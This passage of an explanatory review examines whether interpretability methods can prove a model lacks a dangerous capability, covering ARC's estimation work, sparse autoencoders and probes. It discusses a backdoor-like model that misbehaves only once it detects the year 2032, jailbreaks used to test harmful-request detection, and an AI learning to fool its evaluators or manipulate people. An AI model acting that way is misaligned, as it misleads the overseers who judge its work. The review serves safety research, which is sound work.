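
To decide whether this counts as a full understanding, ARC uses *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves. A fact that had one chance in two of being true adds one bit, and a fact that had one chance in 2¹¹ adds eleven. The total includes every fact about the weights that has to be checked for the explanation to hold, plus whatever is still surprising about the network's performance given the explanation.

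| What ARC had to check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients nearly match in the two remaining wedges | 22 bits |
| The error rate, given all of the above | about 0 bits |

The total is about 40 bits. ARC calls a network fully understood if the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into training it, which measures how unlikely it would be to get a network that good by chance. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make the two coefficients nearly equal, but it didn't measure the amount of optimisation separately.

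ARC's standard for understanding excludes explanations that merely list what a network does, even if the list is accurate. For example, checking every region of a much deeper network one at a time would involve more bits than the weights contain.

The analysis also supports a claim that this network lacks a capability: without further training, it can't pick out the larger number. The network gives the position of the smaller number on all but one input in 13,000, so it gives the position of the larger number on only about one in 13,000. But reversing the signs of its four output weights would make it pick out the larger number, so the claim holds only if the network gets very little further training.

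### The 432-parameter challenge

ARC's next network has 32 parameters and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Even for a network this small, an explanation that checked each region separately was too long, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many regions together. Their estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC says it more or less fully understands this network, but it is less sure of this than it is for the ten-parameter one.

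ARC studied a network with 432 parameters that finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers learned a good deal about the network but don't claim to understand it. One of its sixteen neurons tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest one. Some other neurons calculate what the maximum would be if one particular number were left out. For the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, which is the second largest number. Using this idea, ARC hand-built a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time.

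Many circuit studies would stop there, with a plausible method and a hand-built network that implements it. But the researchers had explained only five of the sixteen neurons, and most of the other eleven have denser connections. They had not matched most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one. Their descriptions of the five neurons were also approximate, and they hadn't worked out how the errors would affect an estimate of the network's accuracy. They could not calculate the 95.3% accuracy from what they knew. ARC therefore challenged others to find a mechanistic method that estimates it as efficiently as sampling does.

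ARC had not met the challenge itself by August 2026, when Paul Christiano announced his return as its executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026). In the discussion below the announcement, ARC said it still couldn't explain even the simplest networks as exhaustively as it wanted, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. Its researchers had analysed the two smallest networks largely by hand, but ARC is looking for methods that work automatically and scale up.

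Another participant in the discussion claimed to have calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The code is private, so outsiders can't check the claim. The AI-written summary reports a calculated accuracy of 0.953019 and the same figure from sampling. Sampling would need roughly 180 billion runs to make all six digits reliable, so the match may mean that both figures came from the same sampled inputs. If so, the participant described the network's errors without deducing how common they are. None of the later posts that ARC lists on its website announces a solution.

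### Events too rare to sample

ARC cares about these estimates mainly because some failures are too rare to show up in tests. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure may almost never happen during testing and then become common when conditions change.

ARC illustrates how structure can help. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three things to be true of a model's output, that each is true once in a million times, and that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

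10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Seeing even one such event by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, and showing that the probability is no higher would take three times as many runs without one, by the 3/n rule. Someone who understands the structure can instead estimate each of the three probabilities from about a million runs and multiply them. If they also analyze what makes each condition true, they might need fewer runs.

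The low probability comes almost entirely from assuming that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Without knowing how the conditions are related, one can prove only that the catastrophe is no more likely than the least likely condition, which again gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁶.

Finding a security vulnerability also takes several steps, but the same reasoning may not apply, because the steps may not be independent. Suppose a model must notice suspicious code, work out how the program uses memory there, and write a working attack, and it manages each step on 1% of programs. If the steps are independent, it succeeds on one program in a million. But if it manages all three steps on the same 1% of programs, it succeeds on 1% of them. The second case seems more likely, because a short program with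 an obvious flaw is easier at every step. To support a claim that the model lacks this capability, a mechanistic explanation would have to show how the steps are related inside the model, including on programs that an attacker has chosen.

A quantitative claim that a model lacks a capability would nevertheless take this general form. For every method of elicitation x that costs no more than the budget B, it would state that

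estimated success rate with x + allowance for error ≤ e

where e is the threshold for having the capability. Behavioural tests can support such a claim when e is 1%, if somebody has tried the right x. When e is one in a billion, sampling is hopeless and the estimate has to come from structure.

ARC's proposed training scheme has one algorithm search for the kinds of input most likely to lead to catastrophe, while another trains the model to avoid catastrophe on them. Better estimates would help that search by showing whether a change to the inputs had raised the probability of catastrophe from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹². But researchers would still need a reason to think that they had considered the most dangerous set of inputs, because an estimate replaces sampling only for a given set.

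### Estimates for networks with random weights

ARC's clearest success so far is with networks that haven't been trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents an algorithm for networks made only of perceptron layers, with weights drawn at random. The algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over random inputs without running it on any.

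The algorithm tracks the distribution of the activations from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron receives 3x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The sum also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2. In later layers the distributions are no longer exact bell curves, so the algorithm also tracks *cumulants*, a series of numbers that starts with the means and covariances, followed by measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

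Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same error on a network n neurons wide, once the required error is small enough. The proof covers neurons that apply polynomial functions, and the researchers tested more common kinds by experiment. In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The researchers measured computation by counting arithmetic operations and didn't optimise the code for speed, so the algorithm often takes longer than sampling on a real computer.

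The results on rare events are the most relevant to claims of absence. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of their four-layer networks so that a neuron outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is a probability. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. With that many runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% even for probabilities a hundred times smaller, about two in a million. It beat the other methods they tried until the probabilities were nearly ten thousand times smaller. These errors are averages over many random networks, so the estimate for a particular network could be further off.

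Only trained networks need to be checked for dangerous capabilities, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the paper, explains why the method for random networks doesn't carry over to them. The algorithm assumes that the largest departures from a bell curve are of the simplest kinds and ignores the rest. Training can make particular complicated departures important, and a trained network's skills would presumably show up in these. ARC hopes to supply the algorithm with information about which ones to track, and to update that information with every step of training. It compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, from one stage of training to the next, to be much harder.

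ARC's other estimation results from 2026 also concern random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that are competitive with sampling on several of them, including estimating the share of possible assignments that satisfy a random set of logical conditions.

ARC has also set up a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to find better methods for random networks with more layers. ARC strongly expects the best possible method to avoid sampling. Two entries suggest that avoiding it isn't easy in practice, though both rely on the participants' own figures. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports an error score, adjusted under the contest's rules, 4.2 times lower than the reference figure for ordinary sampling. The method runs each network on a fixed set of well-spread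 inputs, chosen without looking at the network. A later entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), handles sixteen-layer networks by averaging an estimate computed from the network's weights with one from sampling, which counts for a quarter of the result.

### Christiano's two bets

In his August 2026 announcement, Christiano said that ARC's plan depends on two bets. He is confident about one of them, that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He argues that mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising results, such as those from simulations of billiard balls or counts of prime numbers. He sees no reason why neural networks should be different in kind, although they are far more complex.

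He is much less confident that finding the explanations is practical. ARC is betting that explaining what a network does isn't much harder than training the network to do it, and he puts the odds of this at "less than 50-50". In support of the bet, he notes that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. If gradient descent, the usual training method, can find more complex patterns, perhaps it can find their explanations too.

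Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions that researchers can't answer by sampling. The 10% figure is a personal judgement by someone who chose to lead the project, and the goals go beyond showing that capabilities are absent. But estimating how likely a frontier model is to succeed at a rare and dangerous task would require most of the same advances.

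The AlgZoo results are evidence against the bet on finding explanations. A network with 432 parameters is easy to train, yet ARC's researchers failed to explain one despite substantial effort. Christiano could reply that they worked mostly by hand, while the bet is about automated search. But the automated methods work well only on networks that have learned nothing.

One commenter called the plan a bet that P = NP, the conjecture that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. ARC denied any connection. In its main version of the plan, the explaining algorithm follows all of training and builds the explanation alongside the network, so it doesn't have to find one from the finished weights alone. This weakens the comparison, but it also means that outsiders who have only the weights may be unable to produce an explanation.

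Another commenter argued that people can't tell from a model's computation whether it is aligned with what they want, because that depends on context and on what they meant. This is more of a problem for modelling human behaviour than for finding vulnerabilities, where success is easier to define. ARC says it currently studies only questions with precise mathematical definitions and will turn to observations of the real world later. Commenters also asked whether the approach could handle models that keep learning after release, or many AI agents that interact over a long time.

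ARC expects that a good explanation of a chess-playing network would let researchers estimate the network's chance of winning a game without playing it. If the network sometimes played below its ability, the estimate would be lower for those games. Such an estimate helps predict what a model will do, but a low one doesn't show that the model lacks a capability, because it would also be low for a model that could write attacks but refuses to. Researchers would have to estimate the model's success rate after the prompting and fine-tuning that might overcome the refusal.

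Christiano thinks that if the plan fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months, because the plan's technical claims are specific enough to test.

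## Searching an inventory of a model's features

Enumerative safety relies on explanations that people can read, unlike ARC's estimates. Researchers would look through a list of all a model's features and, if they found none connected with a dangerous capability, conclude that the model lacks it.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* cautions that finding a suspicious feature proves little. Finding none would be more informative, but only if the inventory were close to complete, so the value of the search depends mostly on which features the inventory might lack.

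### How a sparse autoencoder makes the list

Networks seem to have many more features than neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is possible because each feature has its own direction in the space of possible activations, and these directions can overlap slightly. Only three directions can be at right angles to one another in ordinary space, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active at once, they hardly interfere with one another.

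A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites the model's activity x at one token as

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F + ε

Here d₁ to d_F are the directions of the F features in the list, or dictionary, and each f is the strength of one feature on this token, which is zero or positive. The constant b is the same for every token, and ε is the error, whatever the features fail to reproduce. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that calculate the strengths, to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

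‖ε‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term penalises error. The second penalises using many features or strong ones, and the number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

This objective drops some real features. Suppose a single feature with a direction of length 1 is present with true strength a. The autoencoder chooses f to minimise (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero when a is below λ/2. Anthropic's researchers used λ = 5 in their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, so a lone feature weaker than 2.5 would have been recorded as zero. They scaled the activity so that its average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, so in a model with 10,000 dimensions, the typical length would be 100 and the cut-off would be 2.5% of that. Barez and colleagues describe newer designs that avoid this bias, including one that keeps the k strongest features on each token, though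 this still drops any real features that rank below the top k.

In the Sonnet study, published in May 2024, Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features never became active on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. All three dictionaries describe the residual stream at a single point halfway through the model. A complete inventory would need to cover every place in the network where features might appear. By 2025 researchers had published dictionaries for the layers of some smaller models, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports no public attempt to cover every set of activations that a model computes.

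### What the list leaves out

The Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a more informative measure from a 2024 study by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They replaced part of GPT-4's activity with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. An inspector who found nothing dangerous in that dictionary would, in effect, have cleared a much weaker model than the one in use.

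Even a very small error could hide a rare danger. A pattern of ordinary strength that appears on one token in ten million contributes roughly a ten-millionth of the variance, so a dictionary could account for 99.999% of the variance and still miss the pattern completely. Researchers can predict much of the error from the original activity with a linear formula, so it isn't random noise. The dictionaries seem to miss certain kinds of structure systematically.

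Anthropic's researchers also checked the Sonnet dictionaries against things the model certainly knew. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. To look for a borough's feature, the researchers gave Sonnet the borough's name and took the five most active features. Sonnet wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the borough. Even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

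That figure gives a rough idea of what an unsuccessful search is worth. Suppose that an inspector thinks it 50% likely that a model has a certain concept, and that the dictionary contains 60% of the concepts of that kind that the model has. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

### A worked example of a rare concept

Dangerous knowledge is often rarer in text than London boroughs, and dictionaries are less likely to have features for rare concepts. The Sonnet study looked at between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Dictionaries nearly always had features for the common ones and usually lacked them for the rare ones. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency in the text was about one divided by the number of live features, or slightly less.

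If training text mentions a technique for attacking one type of industrial controller once in every 600 million tokens, 12 trillion tokens will contain about 20,000 mentions, which may well be enough for a model to learn it. A concept has an even chance of having its own feature in the largest Sonnet dictionary if it appears about once in every 12 million tokens, and this technique is fifty times rarer.

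Researchers would need about 600 million live features for an even chance that one of them represents the concept. If 65% of the features were again dead, the dictionary would need about 1.7 billion in total. The compute needed to train a dictionary grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. If the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, then fifty times as many features also require fifty times as much text, and the compute rises by a factor of about 2,500.

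Failing to find the feature in the existing dictionary would be very weak evidence that the model lacks it. If the dictionary had a 5% chance of including the feature when the model has it, finding nothing would lower a 50% suspicion to just under 49%.

It may be easier to train a dictionary on text full of the relevant danger, such as industrial attacks. This could work if a concept needs to be common in the dictionary's training data, rather than the model's, for the dictionary to have a feature for it. Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell which mattered, because they trained their dictionaries on text much like the model's own training data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites some evidence for the dictionary's data, a finding that dictionaries trained on general text usually lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat have them.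 But an inspector can choose such text only for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and a full inventory was appealing because it might reveal the others.

A dictionary can also represent a concept without having a feature specifically for it. The Sonnet study notes that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. A search for a "New York City" feature would miss this combination.

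### Different lists from the same model

The number of features depends on the dictionary as well as on the model. One San Francisco feature in the smallest Sonnet dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting, and it has no obvious stopping point. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, points out that a big enough dictionary could have one entry for each piece of training data. Its example is a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features describe the model's method, but a large dictionary might learn nine, one for each coloured shape. Longer lists can therefore be worse explanations. They also don't show what the model would do with a new combination, since a combination gets its own entry only if it appeared in the dictionary's training text.

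Absorption causes a different problem. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not activate on "short" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word, whose direction includes part of the general feature's direction. Similarly, suppose a dictionary has one feature for memory errors and another for a notorious copying function. The memory-error feature might not activate when the model reads a flawed program that uses the function, and an inspector watching that feature could wrongly conclude that the model hadn't recognized the flaw. Researchers can detect absorption by training a probe for the same concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds but the feature doesn't.

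Lists of features also change when researchers repeat the training with a different random starting point. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the features stay the same, and that the rare ones vary most. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports a higher consistency on language-model activations, about 0.80 where 1 is perfect agreement, for autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. That score is an average similarity rather than a count of matching features, so both results could be right. An average of 0.80 would still be low for an inspector who needs the list to include one particular rare feature.

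Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and the overlap between two training runs can give a similar rough estimate of how many features a model has. If each run finds 12 million features, 6 million of them shared, and every feature has the same chance of turning up in a run, then that chance is one half and the model has about 24 million features. Two runs together would find three quarters of them, and seven would find more than 99%. But rare features are much less likely to turn up than common ones, so the real total would be higher and the missing features would be disproportionately rare. The calculation also assumes that each run samples from one true set of features, when the runs may be dividing up the same activity in different ways.

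A small example shows how that can happen. Take four features, each with a direction of length 1:

A = (0.6, 0, 0.8), B = (−0.6, 0, 0.8), C = (0, 0.6, 0.8), D = (0, −0.6, 0.8)

The sums A + B and C + D both equal (0, 0, 1.6), so either pair describes that activity with zero error. Each pair uses two features at strength 1, so the penalty is also the same, and the training objective favors neither. If A and B were labelled "copying text" and "counting characters", and C and D were labelled "memory error" and "attack", an inspector's conclusion about the activity would depend on which pair the autoencoder used.

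The ambiguity disappears when the directions are close enough to perpendicular. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* claims the first proof that a training method for sparse autoencoders recovers every underlying feature. Enumerative safety needs this kind of guarantee, but the proof assumes a particular statistical model in which the activity is a sparse mixture of simple concepts. The method also did well in tests on language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, though these results don't show that those models meet the assumption.

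### Harmless labels

A person or a model also has to decide what each feature means, usually by looking at the text on which it is most active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that this method gives "a false sense of security". The best-known feature in the Sonnet study responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, but most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge.

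Some features may have no good label of this kind. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* compares them to the counter in a computer program that repeats a step ten times. The counter matters to the program but doesn't correspond to anything in its input or output, so only someone who understands the program can say what it is for. The essay also reports a similar finding in small language models, where several features tracked whether a noun was singular or plural. The examples that activated these features most strongly suggested narrower meanings, so an inspector who relied on those examples would have missed what the features did.

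A search for security-related features could overlook one labeled "accounting errors" because it is most active on invoices whose totals don't add up. The same feature might also respond when a program reserves less memory than it fills.

### A concept that a probe found and the dictionary missed

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful requests from the activity of Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters. They disguised some requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and kept other jailbreaks back for the final test. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

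A linear probe on the raw activity separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. No single feature from the dictionary could separate them, even on the training examples. A combination of about twenty features could separate the training examples, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the dictionary's full reconstruction of the activity also did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

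This is close to a direct test of whether enumerative safety can give a false negative. A simple probe could read the information from the model's activity, but a search of the dictionary would have found no adequate "harmful request" feature.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether a dictionary is complete. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts. Someone else in the discussion suggested that the model might have its own concept, "schmarmful", which nearly always agrees with "harmful" but isn't the same. This is a reasonable defence of sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't help enumerative safety much, because an inspector who searches for human concepts in a complete list of the model's concepts could still fail to find them.

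Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field, and their team gave basic research on them a lower priority. Other studies had already found limits to their usefulness. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match sparse autoencoders at several tasks where they had first looked promising, such as spotting low-quality data. Neither group dismissed them, and Smith's team at Google DeepMind still recommended them for exploring puzzling behaviour, where a partial list of features can suggest ideas for researchers to test.

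In the discussion, Marks said that many people who had been excited about sparse autoencoders as a stepping stone to enumerative safety "probably do have a big update to make". He had treated the method as a sophisticated way to cluster activity, and he doubted that exhaustive explanations would be much more valuable than approximate ones. He may be right about debugging a model, but approximate explanations are of little use for showing that something is absent.

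Google DeepMind's team later moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by how well they do on concrete tasks. Its post about the change describes interpretability as good at qualitative insight but "weak at being complete or precise". When a model does something harmful, the team wants to know whether it was scheming or confused, which, according to the post, doesn't require proving "a global negative". The change doesn't make it easier to show that a model lacks a capability, because the team has chosen goals that don't require showing this.

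### From features to weights

Even a perfect list of features would leave out the mechanisms that produce and use them, because features are patterns in activations and the mechanisms are in the weights. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* notes that "with an Arabic feature" is a poor answer to the question of how a network recognises Arabic. The feature might depend on the alphabet alone or on grammar as well, and we could only tell which by examining the computation behind it.

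The essay also questions whether every skill needs a feature. It borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess player might move knights correctly by looking up a stored rule or through a collection of habits. If a network relied on such habits, no feature would stand for the rule, and an inspector who searched for one might wrongly conclude that the network couldn't play chess.

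A layer with two inputs makes the difference between features and weights concrete. Let x be the length that a message claims to have and y its true length, and suppose the layer calculates two outputs:

2x + y and x + 2y

A list of features would contain the two lengths, which are harmless. But the same weights can be written as the sum of two parts. The first adds 1.5(x + y) to both outputs. The second adds 0.5(x − y) to the first output and subtracts it from the second output. The second part compares the two lengths, which is necessary to find the overflow described earlier.

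Parameter decomposition methods search for such parts. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published one called attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. It looks for simple parts that add up to the network's original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. A successor from June 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition, estimates which parts aren't needed for a given input, turns them down by random amounts, and checks that the output stays the same.

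These methods have an advantage for supporting claims that a capability is absent. Suppose that every message in the test data states its length correctly, so that x always equals y. The comparing part then contributes nothing, and no study of activations on that data would reveal it. But the parts have to add up to the layer's weights, and 1.5(x + y) alone doesn't match them, so researchers who had found only that part would know that something was missing.

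Researchers can know that a part of a network exists without knowing what it does. The methods use activity on sample inputs to decide how to divide the weights, so a mechanism that none of the samples use may end up in a remainder that nobody can interpret. Both 2025 studies relied mainly on small networks whose mechanisms the researchers largely knew in advance. In principle, parameter decomposition brings researchers closer to showing that a capability is absent, because it makes the unexplained part of a network visible, but it hasn't yet done so for a model capable enough to cause concern.

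The replacement layers in Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Barez and colleagues call transcoders, describe both what a perceptron layer does and what passes through it. But they approximate the layer instead of dividing up its actual weights, so the graphs need error terms.

### Networks built to be easier to read

If ordinary networks are too tangled to analyze, developers could train less tangled ones. In November 2025, OpenAI described small transformers whose training forced almost all the weights to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The researchers then removed everything these networks didn't need for simple tasks on Python code, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

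Sparse weights would make it easier to account fully for a network, because an inspector would have fewer connections to check and could rule out many harmful combinations from the weights alone. But the published circuits explain only particular tasks. To show that one of these networks lacked a capability, someone would also have to account for the connections those tasks didn't use.

Performance is the other obstacle. OpenAI's sparse networks needed more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, and the researchers found it hard to make them much larger while keeping them legible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that many earlier networks, whose activations were restricted to make them legible, also performed worse than ordinary ones and still allowed superposition. A company could use a legible model for work where safety matters more than ability,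 but inspecting that model would provide no information about the stronger model it sold for everything else.

In 2026, Barez and colleagues reported a gentler approach, in which researchers fine-tune an existing language model together with its sparse autoencoder and push the feature directions towards right angles with one another. Each pattern of activity then has only one description, which removes the ambiguity in the four-feature example. Of the approaches that start from an existing model, this one does the most to make a feature list well defined. But the list can still lack a feature for something that never appeared in the training data.

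### Descriptions in ordinary language

Another line of research uses language models to describe internal activity in words. In most versions, researchers fine-tune a copy of the model under study to read the original's activations and answer questions about them. Barez and colleagues say that a copy usually works better than a different model, which suggests that the original already has much of the ability needed to interpret its own activity. In some experiments, models without this training have detected when researchers inserted a concept into their activations.

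Asking an inspector's questions directly, such as whether the model had noticed a memory error, could avoid some of the dictionary's problems, because the answers aren't limited to a fixed list. But several results from 2026 count against relying on the answers. In one study, models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, than at predicting other models'. In another, investigators with tools for reading activations were no better at predicting what a model would do in altered situations than investigators who saw only its transcripts.

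Researchers found that a system could pass the standard tests of these methods without any access to the model's internals, presumably by guessing from the text. This weakness matters even more for claims of absence, because a description may leave out software flaws only because nothing in the prompt suggested them. To treat an omission as evidence of absence, researchers would have to insert concepts that the text doesn't suggest, count how often the descriptions miss them, and do this for concepts as rare as the one they were worried about.

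## Does a model represent human behaviour?

Some safety researchers want powerful AI systems to contain as little information about people as possible. Kumar, of DeepMind, and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety non-profit), argued for this in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use "human models" to mean the parts of a system that predict or imitate what people want, think or do.

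### The case for leaving people out

The main example is an AI system that designs a city's transport network. Engineers test it on made-up cities, and its designs look good to them. This is fair evidence that the designs are good if the system has no model of the engineers. If it does have one, it may have found designs that merely please them.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that one design in ten is good, that good designs always look good, and that 5% of bad designs look good by accident. The chance that a good-looking design really is good is then

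0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

If the system has learned what convinces its judges, so that half of its bad designs look good, the chance falls to 18%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They concede that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem. Engineers who reject bad designs and then revise the system will slowly select for versions that fool them, but this selection is weaker because they revise the system far less often than it searches for designs.

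They also worry about mistakes in building the system. A faulty system with a good model of human psychology could predict which errors its supervisors will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Accidentally reversing the sign of a system's goal would be much worse if the goal was to satisfy human preferences than if it was to solve puzzles. Two of their other concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own, though they think this is only slightly more likely than in other systems.

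Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it didn't represent any other subject. The plan therefore depends on showing that something is absent from a network.

Hubinger raises several objections to building a model that reasons only about its own subject. It could still create another model that reasons about other things. It would also be less useful, though he thinks that protein folding or nanotechnology alone might bring enormous benefits. It couldn't help with research on aligning other AI systems with what people want, because that requires reasoning about people. It might even make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

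Kumar and Garrabrant also list difficulties. It is hard to describe a useful task without referring to what people want. A transport network, for example, exists to serve people. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. Close supervision adds more, because a system that people correct step by step can learn from the corrections what they notice and miss.

They conclude that human modelling is worth doing either very well or not at all. An inspector might have another reason to prefer a model that doesn't represent people. Activity related to proteins should look quite different from activity related to people, but predicting people's behaviour to help them may look much like predicting it to manipulate them.

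### From word statistics to steering people

"Modelling human behaviour" covers abilities that differ a great deal in what they would require inside a network.

| What the model does | Example | What it would need inside |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the statistics of human text | Continues "I'm sorry for your" with "loss" | Associations between words |
| Estimates a user's traits | Gives a child a simpler answer | A record of the trait that affects the answer |
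| Tracks what a person believes | Predicts that Sally will look for her marble where she left it | A record of her beliefs, separate from the record of the facts |
| Predicts and steers what a person does | Chooses the argument most likely to win over a particular customer | A way to work out how her beliefs and wishes would respond to different messages |

Showing that a model doesn't track people's beliefs would rule out steering only if steering people always required tracking their beliefs.

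### Estimating who the user is

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) looked for estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama-2-Chat, a language model with 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained linear probes to read each trait from the model's activations, using between 2,400 and 4,500 artificial conversations per trait. Probes applied after a prompt that asked the model about the user were right at least 94% of the time.

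In October 2026, *How High Is 0.6?* compared those results with a classifier that only counted words, pairs of words and short strings of letters in the conversation, without using a language model.

| Accuracy | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Counts of words and letters | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

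The probes may therefore have picked up traces of the user's wording. A second set of probes, applied at the end of the user's message with no question about the user added, did worse than the counts on all four traits. As *How High Is 0.6?* points out, this doesn't show that the model has no estimate of its user. To test for one, researchers would need conversations in which word counts don't reveal the trait. For example, one user, and no other in the set, might mention that she left school in the year the Berlin Wall fell. A model that had learned the date could work out her age, but word counts wouldn't reveal it.

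The prompt also affects what the probe measures. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) studied three smaller models over several rounds of conversation and added the words "I think the [trait] of this user is" before applying its probes. A probe that succeeds after those words may show that the model can estimate the trait when prompted to, but not that it does so in ordinary conversation. For a claim about capability, though, the prompted estimate is the relevant one.

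Asking a model directly can give a different answer from probing it. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a frontier reasoning model, to infer users' traits from their past conversations. Kimi beat the baseline of always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. Earlier research had found that Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, also struggled when asked. Yet probes on Llama and Gemma models beat the same baseline in some later layers, so the activations held usable information that a tester who only asked questions might have missed. That baseline is low, however, and the probes may have relied partly on wording.

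### Keeping track of beliefs

Psychologists use stories to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and doesn't see someone move it to a box. A child who understands that Sally's belief is now false will say that she'll look in the basket. Large language models often pass this test but fail when researchers change small details, for example by making a container transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports research that traced many of these errors to poor knowledge of the physical world. A model that has learned only from text may not work out what a person can see through a transparent bag, even if it can represent what that person believes. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't track beliefs.

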